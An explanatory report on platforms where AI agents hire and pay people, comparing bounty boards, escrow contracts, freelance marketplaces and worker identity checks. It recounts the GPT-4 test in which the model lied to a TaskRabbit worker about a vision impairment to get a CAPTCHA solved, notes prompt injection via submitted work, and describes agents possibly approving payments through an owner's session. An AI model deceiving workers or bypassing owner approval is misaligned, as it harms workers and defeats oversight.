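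Workers on Human Pages can see how many jobs an agent has completed, and KlawWorker publishes ratings of both agents and workers. This information can help workers decide whether to accept a job, but an agent with a bad record on Human Pages could register again under another name.

Workers risk exposing their personal information as well as not being paid. On Human Pages, a registered agent can retrieve a worker's full profile, including their email address, messaging accounts and crypto wallets. The free tier allows an agent to view 50 full profiles a day, and additional profiles cost five cents each. The worker may see only the agent's display name and record of past jobs.

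## Crypto bounty boards and on-chain task escrow

A crypto bounty is a public offer to pay tokens to whoever completes a task. A sponsor describes the task and the reward, people submit their work, someone judges it, and the tokens go to the winner's wallet. Crypto bounties are older than the services built for agents. The ethereum.org page *About poidh* dates poidh, a bounty app for real-world tasks, to 2023. An agent can often use a bounty service on the same terms as a person, because the sponsor may need only a wallet or a social media account.

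### Contests, promises and locked money

Superteam, which runs a job board called Superteam Earn, separates bounties from projects. In a bounty, everyone does the work and the best submission wins. In a project, people apply and only the chosen applicant does the work. A contest is worth less to a worker than its advertised reward:

expected pay = reward × chance of winning

In a contest with ten equally good entrants, a $40 bounty is worth $4 on average to each. Unpaid work looked like an abuse in RentAHuman applications, but it is part of the rules in a contest. Contests suit design or photography better than parcel collection, since only one person can collect a parcel.

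Whether the sponsor locks the reward in advance or only promises it depends largely on who runs the bounty. A company can run a board and decide which sponsors may use it. A board can also sit on a social network, where sponsors publish their offers as ordinary posts and pay winners themselves. In a third design, a smart contract holds the reward and releases it according to its rules, without a company handling the money.

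### Superteam Earn: the person appears at the payout

Superteam Earn is the clearest example of a company-run board. Superteam and Solana, a blockchain project, sponsor some of its listings, and outside companies sponsor the rest. Winners of Superteam's and Solana's listings must pass KYC and fill in a payment form, and can expect the money within seven days of submitting the form. Outside sponsors generally pay the wallet linked to the winner's account, and only some ask for KYC. It is unclear how closely Superteam vets these sponsors.

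Sponsors usually pick the winners. If they lack time, an experienced member of the Superteam community may recommend some.

Superteam Earn also lets agents do the work. An agent registers with only a name, receives an API key and a claim code, and can then enter listings marked as open to agents. Superteam's instructions from the first half of 2026 exempt agents from KYC but require a human to claim any winnings by signing in with the code and completing a profile. The instructions do not cover agents that want to sponsor a task, so it is unknown whether an agent may do so or how the person behind it would be identified.

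### Bountycaster: reputation instead of identity

Bountycaster lists bounties posted on the social network Farcaster. A sponsor writes a post with the task and reward and tags a bot, which uses AI to turn the post into a listing. An agent with a Farcaster account could write such a post, although Bountycaster's rules do not mention agents.

Bountycaster's rules, published in May 2025, let users post bounties freely if their account had a "power badge", which only some did, or dated from before Farcaster opened to everyone. Other users could post a bounty of up to $250 if two badge holders liked it, or ask for a manual review. The rules checked an account's standing with other users rather than its owner's identity. It is unclear whether Bountycaster still operates.

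Bountycaster never holds the money, so a worker who finishes the job has only the sponsor's reputation to rely on for payment. The sponsor pays the winner from wallet to wallet, ideally within five business days of the work, and the two settle any disputes between themselves. Bankless, a crypto publication, warns that the sponsor has discretion over the winner and the payout. Other users can add to a reward, but the original poster normally decides who gets it.

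### ERC-8183: a $40 parcel in escrow

A smart contract can replace the sponsor's promise to pay with money already set aside. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common design for such contracts on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The proposal, published on February 25, 2026, was still a draft in late November.

Each job has a client who pays, a provider who does the work and an evaluator who decides whether it is complete. If an agent wants a parcel collected for 40 USDC, the job runs as follows:

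1. **Create:** the agent, as client, records a description, a deadline and the evaluator's wallet address. It can leave the provider blank while it looks for a courier.
2. **Agree:** the agent enters the courier's address, and either of them sets the price at 40 USDC.
3. **Fund:** the agent confirms the price it expects, and the contract moves 40 USDC from the agent's wallet into escrow. If the courier has changed the price in the meantime, the transaction fails.
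4. **Submit:** the courier sends the contract a short reference to the proof, such as a code computed from a photograph. The photograph itself stays elsewhere.
5. **Evaluate:** the evaluator either approves the job, in which case the contract pays the courier, or rejects it, in which case the contract refunds the agent.
6. **Expire:** if the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the agent.

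The last rule favours the payer, unlike the automatic payments on RentAHuman and CarbonSkills. Under ERC-8183, a courier who delivers the parcel on time can still lose the $40 if the evaluator is offline.

#### Who judges the work

The evaluator can be a third party, a smart contract or the client itself. Crapis and colleagues argue that escrow protects the provider because the client cannot withdraw the money alone once the job is funded. This holds only if the client and the evaluator are independent. An agent that evaluates its own job can accept the parcel, reject the work and recover all 40 USDC. The standard has no dispute process, so the rejection is final, and escrow has only shown the courier that the agent had the money.

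The person who receives the parcel would be a better evaluator, if they have a wallet and are willing to use it. A smart contract could also evaluate the job, but a person or another system would first have to report to it that the parcel had arrived.

An outside evaluator may still be corrupt or secretly belong to the client. In *ERC-8183*, the proposal's discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one participant suggests that evaluators put down a deposit that they would lose for bad decisions. The contract would assign evaluators partly at random so that the client could not choose a friend. The deposit would deter cheating only if the evaluator stood to lose more than it could gain. A deposit large enough for one $40 job might be too small for an evaluator that handles a hundred at once.

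As of May 2026, one evaluator service in the same thread was still on a test network and did not yet require deposits. CryptoSlate describes several technical ways to verify outcomes or support an evaluator's judgement, but none is a settled standard.

#### The sample contract has an administrator

The proposal includes sample code that developers can copy. In this code, an administrator can change the fees and even replace the contract's program. The worker receives:

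worker's pay = reward × (1 − platform fee − evaluator fee)

With a platform fee of 2% and an evaluator fee of 1%, for example, the courier would receive $38.80 of the $40. The contract applies whatever rates are in force when the evaluator approves the work. The administrator could therefore raise the fees after the courier has started, and the code allows fees of up to 100% of the reward. The evaluator earns its fee only by approving a job, which gives it a financial reason to approve.

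The sample code also leaves out the price check in step 3, although the written standard requires it. A courier could raise the price just before the agent funds the job, and the contract would take the higher amount, up to the limit the agent had authorised. Developers can correct these problems, but a worker would have to read the particular contract's code to know whether they had.

#### What the contract can know

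The contract records three wallet addresses, a description, a price, a deadline and the job's status. These records do not show whether an address belongs to a person or a program, or whether one person controls all three.

Developers can add identity checks through a "hook", a separate contract that runs before or after each step. Crapis and colleagues give a KYC check before funding as one example. But the client chooses the hook when creating the job, and may choose none. In the sample code, the administrator can limit which hooks clients use but cannot make one compulsory without replacing the program. A KYC hook therefore identifies only clients who agree to it, unless workers or the website listing the jobs refuse all others. Without such a check, the payer's grade depends on where the USDC came from.

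### Contracts that people can earn from

People can take jobs on poidh and Claw Earn, and apparently on Taskmarket. In other markets, such as the one that the crypto exchange OKX opened in June 2026, agents hire only other agents.

#### poidh pays for photographs

On poidh, short for "pics or it didn't happen", a sponsor locks a reward in a contract, and anyone can submit a photograph or other proof. Poidh's June 2026 instructions for agents explain how to post a task, view the submitted images, choose a winner and release the money. One example task is to photograph the Brooklyn Bridge at sunset. The contract deducts 2.5% from the reward, and the winner must then withdraw the rest.

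The instructions tell the agent to ask its user before it posts a bounty or accepts a winner, but poidh's contract does not enforce this because it checks only for a valid signature from the wallet. The contract also rejects sponsors whose wallets are smart contracts, which can have built-in spending rules. An owner who wants to limit an agent on poidh must therefore do so another way, such as through the software that signs its transactions.

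A sole sponsor has complete control over approval, which poidh's *about pics or it didn’t happen* called the app's main flaw in an early version. poidh later introduced open bounties, in which other people can add money and vote on the sponsor's proposed winner. Votes count in proportion to contributions, and the sponsor automatically votes yes. If an agent sponsors a bounty and puts in $25 of the $40 reward, its choice wins however the others vote. Other contributors can block the agent's choice only if they supply at least half of the money.

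#### Claw Earn replaces identity with deposits

AI Agent Store's Claw Earn was still in beta in November 2026. It mainly lets people hire agents, but agents can also hire people. Anyone with a funded wallet can take part without providing an email address. The smallest task for a human worker pays 9 USDC, from which Claw Earn takes 10%.

Before starting, workers must deposit 30% of the reward for their first completed task, 20% for the next two and 10% after that. A first-time courier on a $40 job needs $12 in USDC, plus a little ether for transaction fees, to earn $36. If the agent approves the work or does not respond for 48 hours, the courier receives the $36 and gets the deposit back. If the courier misses the deadline or the agent rejects the work, the courier loses the deposit.

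An agent that rejects work also forfeits the $4 fee. If it has little history on the site, the contract returns $10.80 of the remaining $36 immediately and locks the other $25.20 (70%). According to AI Agent Store's *Agent Guide*, the agent can unlock this money by approving work from three different workers, giving each at least four stars, and approving payments that total at least $50.40, twice the locked amount. This discourages agents from rejecting good work and starting again with a new wallet, but does not reveal who owns either wallet.

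The company behind the site, MB Skydis, cannot pause the escrow contracts or withdraw money from them. It still controls the website and the API, which users need to submit work and see tasks. AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service* let the company suspend users but rule out mediating or reversing a payment. They also make whoever deploys an agent solely responsible for its behaviour. If the deployer joined with only a wallet, a wronged worker may not have the deployer's name.

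In June 2026, AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Marketplace* had only four open tasks, all nearly identical offers to recruit new task creators.

#### Taskmarket

On Taskmarket (2026), customers lock USDC from their wallets in escrow, and workers receive it when the customer accepts the work. Glama's *taskmarket mcp* lists a third-party tool that lets an agent create a funded task from its own wallet. According to OpSpawn's *How I Earned USDC Completing AI Agent Bounties on TaskMarket*, customers and workers can each be people or agents. This is a user's promotional post, so it is weak evidence of how many people earn anything there. The open tasks The Block found in November, when Visa CLI launched, were for verified agents.

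Taskmarket warns agents not to treat messages and proofs as instructions. This matters when an agent judges work, because a worker could submit a file containing text meant to make the agent approve the work.

| Service | Latest evidence of operation | Can an agent be the sponsor? | Review of sponsors | Reward before the work | KYC for winners | Payer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superteam Earn | Listings open to agents, first half of 2026 | Unknown | Unclear for outside sponsors | No escrow described | Required for Superteam's and Solana's own listings; occasional for others | Unknown |
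| Bountycaster | Rules from May 2025 | Not mentioned | Account's standing, or manual review | Promised | None described | Indirect or none, depending on the source of the tokens |
| poidh | App listing, July 2026 | Yes | None in the contract | Locked | None in the contract | Indirect or none, depending on the source of the tokens |
| Claw Earn | Beta, November 2026 | Yes | No approval needed | Locked | None described | Indirect or none, depending on the source of the tokens |
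| Taskmarket | Open tasks, November 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Locked | Unknown | Unknown |

### Why physical tasks fit badly

Claw Earn's example tasks are an analysis of 50 competitors for 150 USDC, ten advertisements for 80 USDC and an outline for a web page for 60 USDC. An agent can inspect all of this work in full, but for a parcel delivery it has to rely on evidence the worker chose to send. A genuine photograph of a box on a doorstep may not show who carried it there or when, and the worker can alter the location data.

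poidh is a partial exception because it was designed for offline tasks, such as replacing basketball nets in local parks. Its agent instructions ask the model to judge whether a submission looks genuine. For videos, however, they tell it to rely on the thumbnail or any available metadata, which would be poor evidence that someone walked a route or handed over a package.

The amount in escrow may also have little relation to how much money could be lost. If a courier loses a $500 parcel, the contract can refund the $40 reward. On Claw Earn the courier would also lose a deposit of up to $12, but the parcel's owner would still be hundreds of dollars short. To recover the rest, the owner would need the courier's name, which the contract doesn't contain.

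Workers take a privacy risk too. poidh turns every submission, including those that don't win, into an NFT (a unique token on the blockchain). A worker who often submits photographs of nearby places may build up a public record of their movements under one wallet address.

### Open posting or sponsor review

The best argument for open posting is that it makes paid work open to more people. *Bountycaster*, a post introducing the service, advertises payments that reach people within seconds wherever they live. poidh is meant to let newcomers earn their first crypto without opening an exchange account. This could help people like the lawyer in JURIST, whom RentAHuman turned away because of his country, although sanctions can also restrict crypto payments.

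Open services have their own financial barriers. Someone with no crypto cannot pay Claw Earn's deposit. Submitting a photograph on poidh involves a transaction fee, so a newcomer may need some crypto before earning any.

A more distinctive advantage of on-chain escrow is its public record. Anyone can see whether a wallet funded its earlier jobs and how often its workers were paid or rejected. By contrast, Mehta and Deshkumar could not establish from RentAHuman's task feed whether posters had cheated their applicants. Crapis and colleagues recommend feeding escrow outcomes into a separate reputation system. However, the record does not show whether a rejection was fair, and a new wallet has no record.

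The argument for reviewing sponsors is that they may post harmful tasks, and an escrow contract will pay for a fraudulent financial account just as it will for a photograph of a bridge. Claw Earn's locked refunds make it expensive to cheat workers, but they add no cost for a sponsor who pays promptly for a harmful task. A reviewer could reject the task before anyone accepts it, or require the sponsor to identify themselves.

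Review also takes time, can exclude honest sponsors who lack the right documents, and may miss a harmless-looking errand that is part of a harmful plan. These drawbacks probably outweigh the benefit for a $5 photograph of a public place, but the case for review is much stronger for tasks that involve other people's accounts, homes or identities. A board could review its sponsors and also lock their money in a contract, but none of these five services clearly does both.

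## Freelance and microtask marketplaces

Marketplaces built for human clients come closer than the bounty boards to both reviewing sponsors and locking their funds. Upwork, a large freelance site, can ask a client for government ID and holds payments in escrow. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very small online tasks, ties each customer to an Amazon account. These companies wrote their rules for people who hire people, so an agent usually works through an account that somebody already holds.

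### How Upwork checks a client

Upwork chooses when to check a client's identity, so a client can have a working account without having shown ID. To start a check, Upwork emails the client, who has seven days to respond and may have to provide government ID, a phone number, and a selfie or a video meeting. If the client misses the deadline, Upwork may put the account on hold.

Upwork clients can pay with major credit cards or prepaid cards, according to the company's *How to add a credit or prepaid card to pay freelancers*. Clients with enough billing history may also be able to pay from a bank account, but Upwork requires them to keep a backup method, such as a card or PayPal.

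Freelancers can see on each job post whether Upwork has verified the client's billing method. Until it has, the company cannot process payments to the freelancer, according to Upwork's *Unverified Billing Methods*. This verification isn't an identity check, but a freelancer could easily mistake it for one, just as a RentAHuman worker could misunderstand what "verified" means for an agent.

The grade therefore changes over the life of an account. Once a client has shown ID, Upwork has checked the payer directly. Before that, the check is usually indirect, through the card issuer or bank. The check is weakest when a client pays with a prepaid card that has no named holder and Upwork hasn't yet asked for ID. Upwork may catch such clients early, but it doesn't promise to on its help pages.

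#### Bots need permission

Under Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly*, as of July 2026, automation includes any script, browser extension or outside service that sends requests automatically or acts faster than a person could. Anyone who uses one without approval risks a warning, a temporary restriction or a permanent block. Upwork says it makes no exceptions for productivity tools, even harmless ones.

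The permitted alternative was an API key, which Upwork grants only for a specific use, after reviewing that use and the applicant's account. A developer who copies login tokens from a browser into a script can still lose access.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* assumes that an agent can hire through Fiverr or Upwork if its user gives it card details or a login. That may be technically possible, but an agent that used its user's login to operate the Upwork website would probably break Upwork's automation rules.

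### What an AI assistant can do on Upwork

In March 2026, Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said that a small number of agents were trying to open accounts and post jobs. She said they weren't very good at it because they didn't understand the work well enough to describe it (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*).

Over the following months, Upwork built official connections to AI tools. In April, it launched an app inside ChatGPT that could find freelancers and draft a job post, but users had to go to Upwork's site to agree a contract and pay (Upwork, 2026). In June, it added a connector for Anthropic's Claude, which also left hiring to the website (Upwork, 2026). In August, it opened an MCP server that works with any compatible AI tool, at no extra charge.

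Upwork (2026) reports that by August, agents were also trying to log in on behalf of their users. These agents use an existing client's identity, whereas the request Brown described in March was for agents to open their own accounts as new and possibly unknown clients. The MCP server supports only agents that log in for a user, because every connection runs through an authenticated Upwork account.

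The first terms for the server sorted an agent's actions by how much could go wrong. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, summarises the version of June 30:

- **Read actions:** the agent can search and view profiles without confirmation.
- **Draft-confirm actions:** the agent prepares a job post, message or proposal, and the user confirms it before it goes out.
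- **Binding actions:** signing a contract or moving money requires the user to authenticate on Upwork's own site.

Upwork revised these terms a week later, but its help pages in late November still followed the same pattern. The instructions for Upwork in ChatGPT and Upwork in Claude differ on one step, the hiring offer.

| Action by a client | In ChatGPT | In Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a job | In the chat, after the user confirms | In the chat, after the user confirms |
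| Prepare a hiring offer | In the chat | In the chat |
| Send the offer | The user does this on Upwork's site | Unclear |
| Put money in escrow | The user does this on Upwork's site | The user does this on Upwork's site |
| Approve a payment | The user does this on Upwork's site | The user does this on Upwork's site |

The Claude page's list of steps that a user must finish on Upwork's site doesn't include sending an offer. Claude may be able to send one after the user confirms in the chat, or the list may be incomplete. The page isn't entirely reliable, because it says in one place that Claude publishes a job directly and in another that the user must still publish it on Upwork.

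Either way, a signed-in user has to fund the escrow and approve the payment. Claude also can't change a contract's weekly hour limit, which caps the bill for hourly work. At $20 an hour, an agent that could raise the limit from 10 hours to 40 could raise its owner's maximum weekly bill from $200 to $800 without approving any payment.

Assistants still have some power over workers. They can decline applicants and pause or end contracts, though Claude normally asks the user to confirm first. A freelancer could lose a contract because a client approved a chatbot's suggestion.

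#### A signed-in account or a signed-in person?

Upwork clearly intends a human to approve each payment, but its website can verify only that the session is authenticated. An agent controlling a browser in which its owner is already logged in may therefore be able to approve payments itself. Upwork's automation rules forbid this and the company monitors for it, but no published test has measured how often it detects violations.

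Even a genuine confirmation can be a weak check, because a client who receives 20 drafts a day may stop reading them. A founder quoted in Upwork's August announcement praised the system for previewing every change and requiring his explicit confirmation, but the experience of a customer quoted in a press release may not be typical.

#### Agents as a source of demand

Upwork (2026) told investors on its November 2 earnings call, also covered in PYMNTS's *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (2026), that the value of work started through its MCP server grew by more than 150% from September to October. The company didn't give a dollar figure for either month, so the September value could have been very small compared with the $914 million that clients spent through Upwork in the whole third quarter. The October figure also includes jobs for which a person typed every instruction.

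On the same call, Upwork announced the public beta of Upwork Now, which connects "any AI agent or client" with freelancers who are online and ready to start immediately. According to ConductAtlas, clients need a positive balance or an active payment method before they can send an offer or a message there. This protects freelancers from clients who can't pay, but it also means the money may be in place before an agent starts looking for help. It is unclear whether a person must approve each payment on Upwork Now. Upwork would have reason to relax the approval rule, because a product that promises immediate help is less appealing if the agent has to wait for its owner's approval.

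### Mechanical Turk: a program can post and pay

Mechanical Turk's customers, called requesters, have long used software to post tasks by the thousand, collect the answers and approve payment, without anyone signing in for each job. An AI agent can do the same without any new technology, as long as its operator has an account.

Amazon Mechanical Turk closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, though existing users can continue to use it, according to a notice in its *Participation Agreement*.

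Each requester's account is linked to an Amazon account or an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Requesters must be at least 18, give accurate information and provide more if Amazon wants to verify their identity. They may not register through more than one Amazon account. Under the agreement, Amazon may check requesters directly but doesn't have to, and it is not responsible for screening requesters or workers. The usual check is indirect, through the bank or card used to buy the account's credit.

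The agreement also forbids requesters from letting "any other person or entity" request tasks through their account. Read literally, this clause should not exclude a requester's own agent, since software is not a person or a legal entity and the agreement expressly covers access "by automated means". The clause would be a problem for a company that let another company's agent use its account. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* makes users responsible for any script or automation tool they use.

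Workers, however, must use their own judgement, and Amazon may suspend them and take their earnings if they let a bot answer. On Upwork, a freelancer's AI assistant can write proposals and submit finished work. Two assistants could exchange most of the messages on a job, while a person on each side signs the contract.

Amazon does not resolve disputes between requesters and workers or guarantee payment. A requester must have good cause to reject work, but the worker can't appeal to an administrator, as a RentAHuman worker can. However, if Amazon closes a requester's account, it treats finished but unreviewed tasks as accepted and pays the workers.

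### What changes with a prepaid balance

Most Mechanical Turk requesters buy credit before they post. The credit must cover everything they could owe:

credit needed = rewards to workers + fees

With a 20% fee, for example, 100 tasks at 50 cents each require $60 upfront. AWS can instead invoice approved requesters after the work, but then it needs to know whom to bill.

Suppose an operator wants an agent to buy ten $40 jobs with no fees. With a card on file, the site charges the card as each job comes up. The card issuer can decline any of these charges, and the operator may notice a problem after the second one. With a prepaid balance, the issuer sees a single $400 charge. The agent can then spend the balance over several months without the issuer seeing the individual jobs, and cancelling the card doesn't stop the spending.

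The prepaid balance does limit the operator's losses. The agent can lose at most $400 plus any top-ups, whereas with a card on file it can lose up to the limit set by the site or the card issuer. A small balance is a crude spending cap, but the agent can't raise it unless it is able to add money.

Prepayment also makes it harder to link a payer to a job. The issuer identified the depositor, but if the account later changes hands, the new user spends money that traces back to the old one. If an account holds both card and crypto deposits, the site usually can't determine which deposit paid for a particular task. An investigator would then have one identified depositor but no proof that this person ordered the job.

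Mechanical Turk's agreement closes some of these gaps. Requesters cannot transfer credit to another account, and Amazon refunds unused credit only to the payment method used to buy it. These rules stop people from using a balance to move money between strangers.

#### LaborX, Microworkers and SproutGigs

LaborX is a freelance marketplace built around crypto, where clients can lock payment in a smart contract. Microworkers and SproutGigs are closer to Mechanical Turk. Their clients load a balance and spend it on small online tasks, such as testing a sign-up page.

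None of the three has a firm grade because their current deposit methods and client checks are unconfirmed, and small sites can add or drop a payment provider at short notice. A card deposit would normally provide an indirect check. The grade for a crypto deposit would depend on where the tokens came from, as it does on Human Pages and poidh.

Cardholders can dispute a deposit, so a site that takes cards has a reason to know its clients and limit suspicious accounts. Crypto deposits can't be reversed this way, so a site that takes them loses less when a client is dishonest. It still has other reasons to check clients, including the law and its reputation with workers.

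### Fiverr, TaskRabbit and the GPT-4 test

On Fiverr, buyers pay when they order a freelancer's service. TaskRabbit, which supplies people for local jobs such as furniture assembly, normally charges the client's card after the work. Card payment gives both sites at least an indirect check on the client's identity when the card issuer knows the cardholder. It is unconfirmed whether either site currently asks clients for ID or lets AI agents place orders.

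TaskRabbit comes up in discussions of AI because of a test from early 2023, which OpenAI described in the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Alignment Research Center examined whether an early version of the model could acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In one exercise, the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. The model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

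In the episode often retold as the first time an AI hired a human, a researcher operated the TaskRabbit account. The model could not use a web browser, so the researcher carried out its commands and reported what appeared on the site. OpenAI's summary doesn't trace the payment, but the model had no card or bank account of its own, and any money had to pass through a session that a researcher controlled.

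The test was meant to find out whether a language model could deceive a worker about who was asking, and it is good evidence that one could. It didn't test whether an agent could open a client account or pay. People at a research organisation ran the TaskRabbit account, so a complaint from the worker would have led the company to them.

### When an agent uses its operator's account

When an agent uses its operator's verified account, the platform knows who the operator is, but the operator may not have approved the job. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes this problem and that of an unidentified payer in separate scenarios. In one, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. In the other, the user is anonymous and nobody knows what they intended.

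Suppose an owner asks an agent to get an app tested for $40, and the agent misjudges the job and tries to hire ten testers at $40 each. On Upwork, the owner should see the job post before it goes out and must then fund the escrow on the website, so the mistake costs nothing if the owner reads either page. On Mechanical Turk, the agent could post ten tasks and approve all the results, and the owner might find out only by noticing that the account balance had fallen by $400 plus fees.

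For the worker, the second case is still much better than an unknown payer. Upwork's beta terms held users responsible for everything a connected agent did, as if they had done it themselves. ConductAtlas reads this as covering even draft actions that the user never confirmed. Those actions aren't supposed to go ahead without confirmation, but on this reading the user bears the loss if that safeguard fails. Mechanical Turk makes account holders solely responsible for any action under their account. An operator on either site would have a hard time refusing to pay by blaming the agent.

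Upwork also required agents' messages and job posts to be labeled as written by an AI agent. This label gives freelancers more information than RentAHuman's public label did, but it doesn't name the client and may disappear if the user copies the text into a new message.

An owner can disconnect an agent from Upwork at any time. This prevents further actions but doesn't undo a job that a freelancer has already started.

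As with stolen funds, the person on record may be a victim, in this case of a thief who used their login to connect an agent. Amazon tells users to report unauthorised activity immediately and warns that they may lose their credit through fraudulent transactions "with no recourse". Investigators can't begin without the account owner's name, but once they have it they still need to find out who connected the agent and what instructions it had.

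### An identified client can still post a harmful job

People were buying abusive work online long before AI agents could. *Dirty Jobs* (Motoyama et al., 2011) analysed more than seven years of data from the marketplace Freelancer.com and found that about 30% of its jobs involved abuse of web services. The largest categories included creating accounts in bulk, planting links on social networks and trying to manipulate search results. Bulk account creation later appeared on RentAHuman too.

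The 30% includes jobs, such as search manipulation, that broke a website's rules but not necessarily the law, so a stricter definition would have given a lower figure. The study is also 15 years old and doesn't describe Freelancer.com today. But it does show that having human clients with accounts isn't enough to make a marketplace safe.

Identity checks might have deterred some of those clients, particularly the ones who knew they were breaking the law, but would have done less to deter those who saw planted links as ordinary marketing. Somebody has to review the tasks themselves to stop those jobs. In Mechanical Turk's agreement, Amazon disclaims control over the legality of tasks but reserves the right to investigate and remove them. Upwork can refuse a client or an API key, but a job post that an AI assistant drafts in fluent, businesslike English may attract less suspicion than a clumsily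 written one.

### Grades

| Marketplace | Who can hold a client account | Automated use | Money in | Payer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork | A client who must show ID when asked | Approved API keys and connected assistants; other bots forbidden | Cards, including prepaid; PayPal; some bank accounts | Direct once the client has shown ID; usually indirect before |
| Mechanical Turk | Existing requesters with an Amazon or AWS account | Allowed; the account holder is responsible | Prepaid credit or AWS invoice | Usually indirect; direct if Amazon has verified the requester |
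| Fiverr | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Payment with the order | Indirect, if the card issuer knows the buyer |
| TaskRabbit | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Card charged after the work | Indirect, if the card issuer knows the client |
| LaborX | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Crypto | Unknown |
| Microworkers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Prepaid balance | Unknown |
| SproutGigs | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Prepaid balance | Unknown |

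The grades for Upwork and Mechanical Turk are based on the companies' own documents and ConductAtlas's summaries, not on tests. Upwork has the stronger payer check and also requires a person to act before an agent's payment goes through. On Mechanical Turk, verifying the payer doesn't ensure that a person is involved in each payment, since a requester whom Amazon has fully verified can still let a program make them all.

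## What workers must show before they are paid

What workers must show before they are paid usually depends more on the payment method than on the task. A courier who collects a parcel for $40 may have to show a passport and a selfie, or only a wallet address. Someone paid through Stripe to phone a library could face a stricter check than someone paid in USDC to enter a stranger's home.

### Six kinds of check

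| Check | Who usually runs it | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email or wallet address | Platform | Somebody can read the mailbox or, if the site asks for a signature, use the wallet | Whether this is a person, and how many addresses they have |
| Phone number | Platform | Somebody can receive a code at the number | The person's name, and how many numbers they have |
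| Liveness check | Specialist company | A living person was in front of the camera | The person's name, and whether they have passed before under another account |
| Personhood score | Scoring service | The account resembles those of real, separate people | Name, age and location |
| Government document | Payment processor or exchange | Legal name and date of birth; a matching selfie connects them to a face | Who uses the account later |
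| Criminal background check | Screening company | The records searched contain no match | Offences recorded elsewhere or never recorded |

The list runs roughly from the weakest check to the strongest, but the checks verify different things. For example, a background check depends on an identity check, because a search under a false name will probably find nothing.

A wallet address on its own is very weak evidence of who a worker is. A worker can type any address into a profile, and a typing mistake could send the payment to a stranger. A phone number is a little better because, in countries that require ID to buy a SIM card, the phone company may know the worker's name, but the platform still has only the number.

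In a liveness check, software looks for signs that the camera is seeing a photograph, mask or recording instead of a face. KlawWorker's middle tier uses a Bitcoin ATM or a service called ByteVault for this. KlawWorker claims that the check confirms "real human identity without KYC", but it confirms only that a human is present. To find out whether the same person has passed before, a company must compare the new face with earlier ones, so it has to keep some form of biometric record.

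Someone might pass a face check under pressure or for a fee and then hand over the account, and even a perfect check can't show why they took it. *SoK* (2023), a review of ways to verify people online, calls coercion hard to combat technically. It also describes how hard it is to establish, without a central authority, that a user is human, unique and in a particular place. For an agent that needs a parcel collected, the worker's location matters most, and a face check doesn't establish it.

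### How a personhood score adds up

The humanity scores on Human Pages come from Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, which combines several weak signals. A user collects "stamps", which Human Passport awards for evidence such as crypto transactions, government ID, social media accounts and a 3D face check. The score is a simple sum:

score = weight of stamp 1 + weight of stamp 2 + …

A user normally passes with a score of 20. The weights in Human Passport's *Passport Stamp Weights* give these results for three imaginary workers:

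| Worker | Stamps | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular Ethereum user | Ethereum activity (22.541) | 22.541 | Pass |
| Has ID but no crypto history | Government ID (16.026), Discord (2.8), phone (1.521) | 20.347 | Pass |
| Has neither ID nor crypto history | Face check (6.0), email (4.0), Discord (2.8), Steam (2.8), phone (1.521) | 17.121 | Fail |

The first worker passes without showing a face or a document, while the third fails despite showing a living face and proving control of four accounts. This scoring makes some sense for stopping one person from running many accounts, since a long transaction history is hard to fake and a Discord account is easy to create. It makes less sense for choosing a courier, because it favours people who already use crypto.

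Human Passport acknowledges in *Scoring thresholds* that some fake accounts will pass at a threshold of 20 and that higher thresholds can shut out honest users. All three workers would fail at 25. The company calls a threshold of 20 "effective" and one of 30 "most effective" but gives no error rates there, so an agent that filters by score can't tell how many suitable workers it has excluded.

The evidence behind a score also changes. According to Human Passport's *Stamp re-weight* (2026), stamps expire after 90 days, and the company adjusts their weights as the owners of fake accounts adapt. In January 2026, it raised the Discord stamp from 0.516 to 2.8 points and the face check from 5 to 6. It retired the stamps from two other personhood projects, BrightID and Idena, because of low activity and recurring verification problems.

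*Knowledge Transfer*, a post on Gitcoin's governance forum, suggested a more concrete measure, the dollar cost of forging a user's identity. This cost matters most when a task pays once per person. If it costs $3 to forge an account that passes the check, someone who takes all 500 places on a social media task would lose money at $1 per place but make a profit at $5. Uniqueness hardly matters for parcel collection, because a courier with ten accounts still has to collect ten parcels.

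*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) compares proofs of personhood on inclusion, equality, security and privacy, using ratings it describes as subjective. A platform that hires people should probably give inclusion more weight than one that gives away tokens, since a false rejection can keep somebody from getting a job.

### Stripe Connect

Stripe Connect is the main system that platforms in this market use to pay workers' bank accounts. Besides giving the personal details that Stripe first asks US workers for, workers must provide an account to receive the money and accept Stripe's terms. Stripe's *Required verification information* also lists an email address, phone number, nationality, passport and proof of liveness as requirements for some countries and account types.

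Stripe's *Service agreement types* distinguishes a full agreement, under which Stripe serves the worker directly, from a recipient agreement, under which the worker has a relationship only with the platform. Workers under a recipient agreement can't accept card payments, and transfers take an extra 24 hours to reach their Stripe balance. They must also go to the platform for support, which could be difficult if the platform is a three-person start-up with hundreds of thousands of profiles.

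#### When Stripe asks for more

At registration, a platform can collect everything Stripe might need, or collect only the minimum and ask for the rest later. Collecting the minimum makes it easier to join. Stripe usually requires the remaining information after a set time or once payments reach a set value, and pauses payments or payouts if it doesn't arrive. A worker could therefore complete several jobs before learning that a document is unacceptable.

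Stripe's *US connected accounts accepting card payments verification requirement changes*, from a 2023–24 update, covers accounts that can take card payments. Stripe would verify the tax number for such an account once payments reached $600 or 30 days had passed since the first charge, whichever came first. A courier earning $40 per parcel would reach $600 on the fifteenth parcel.

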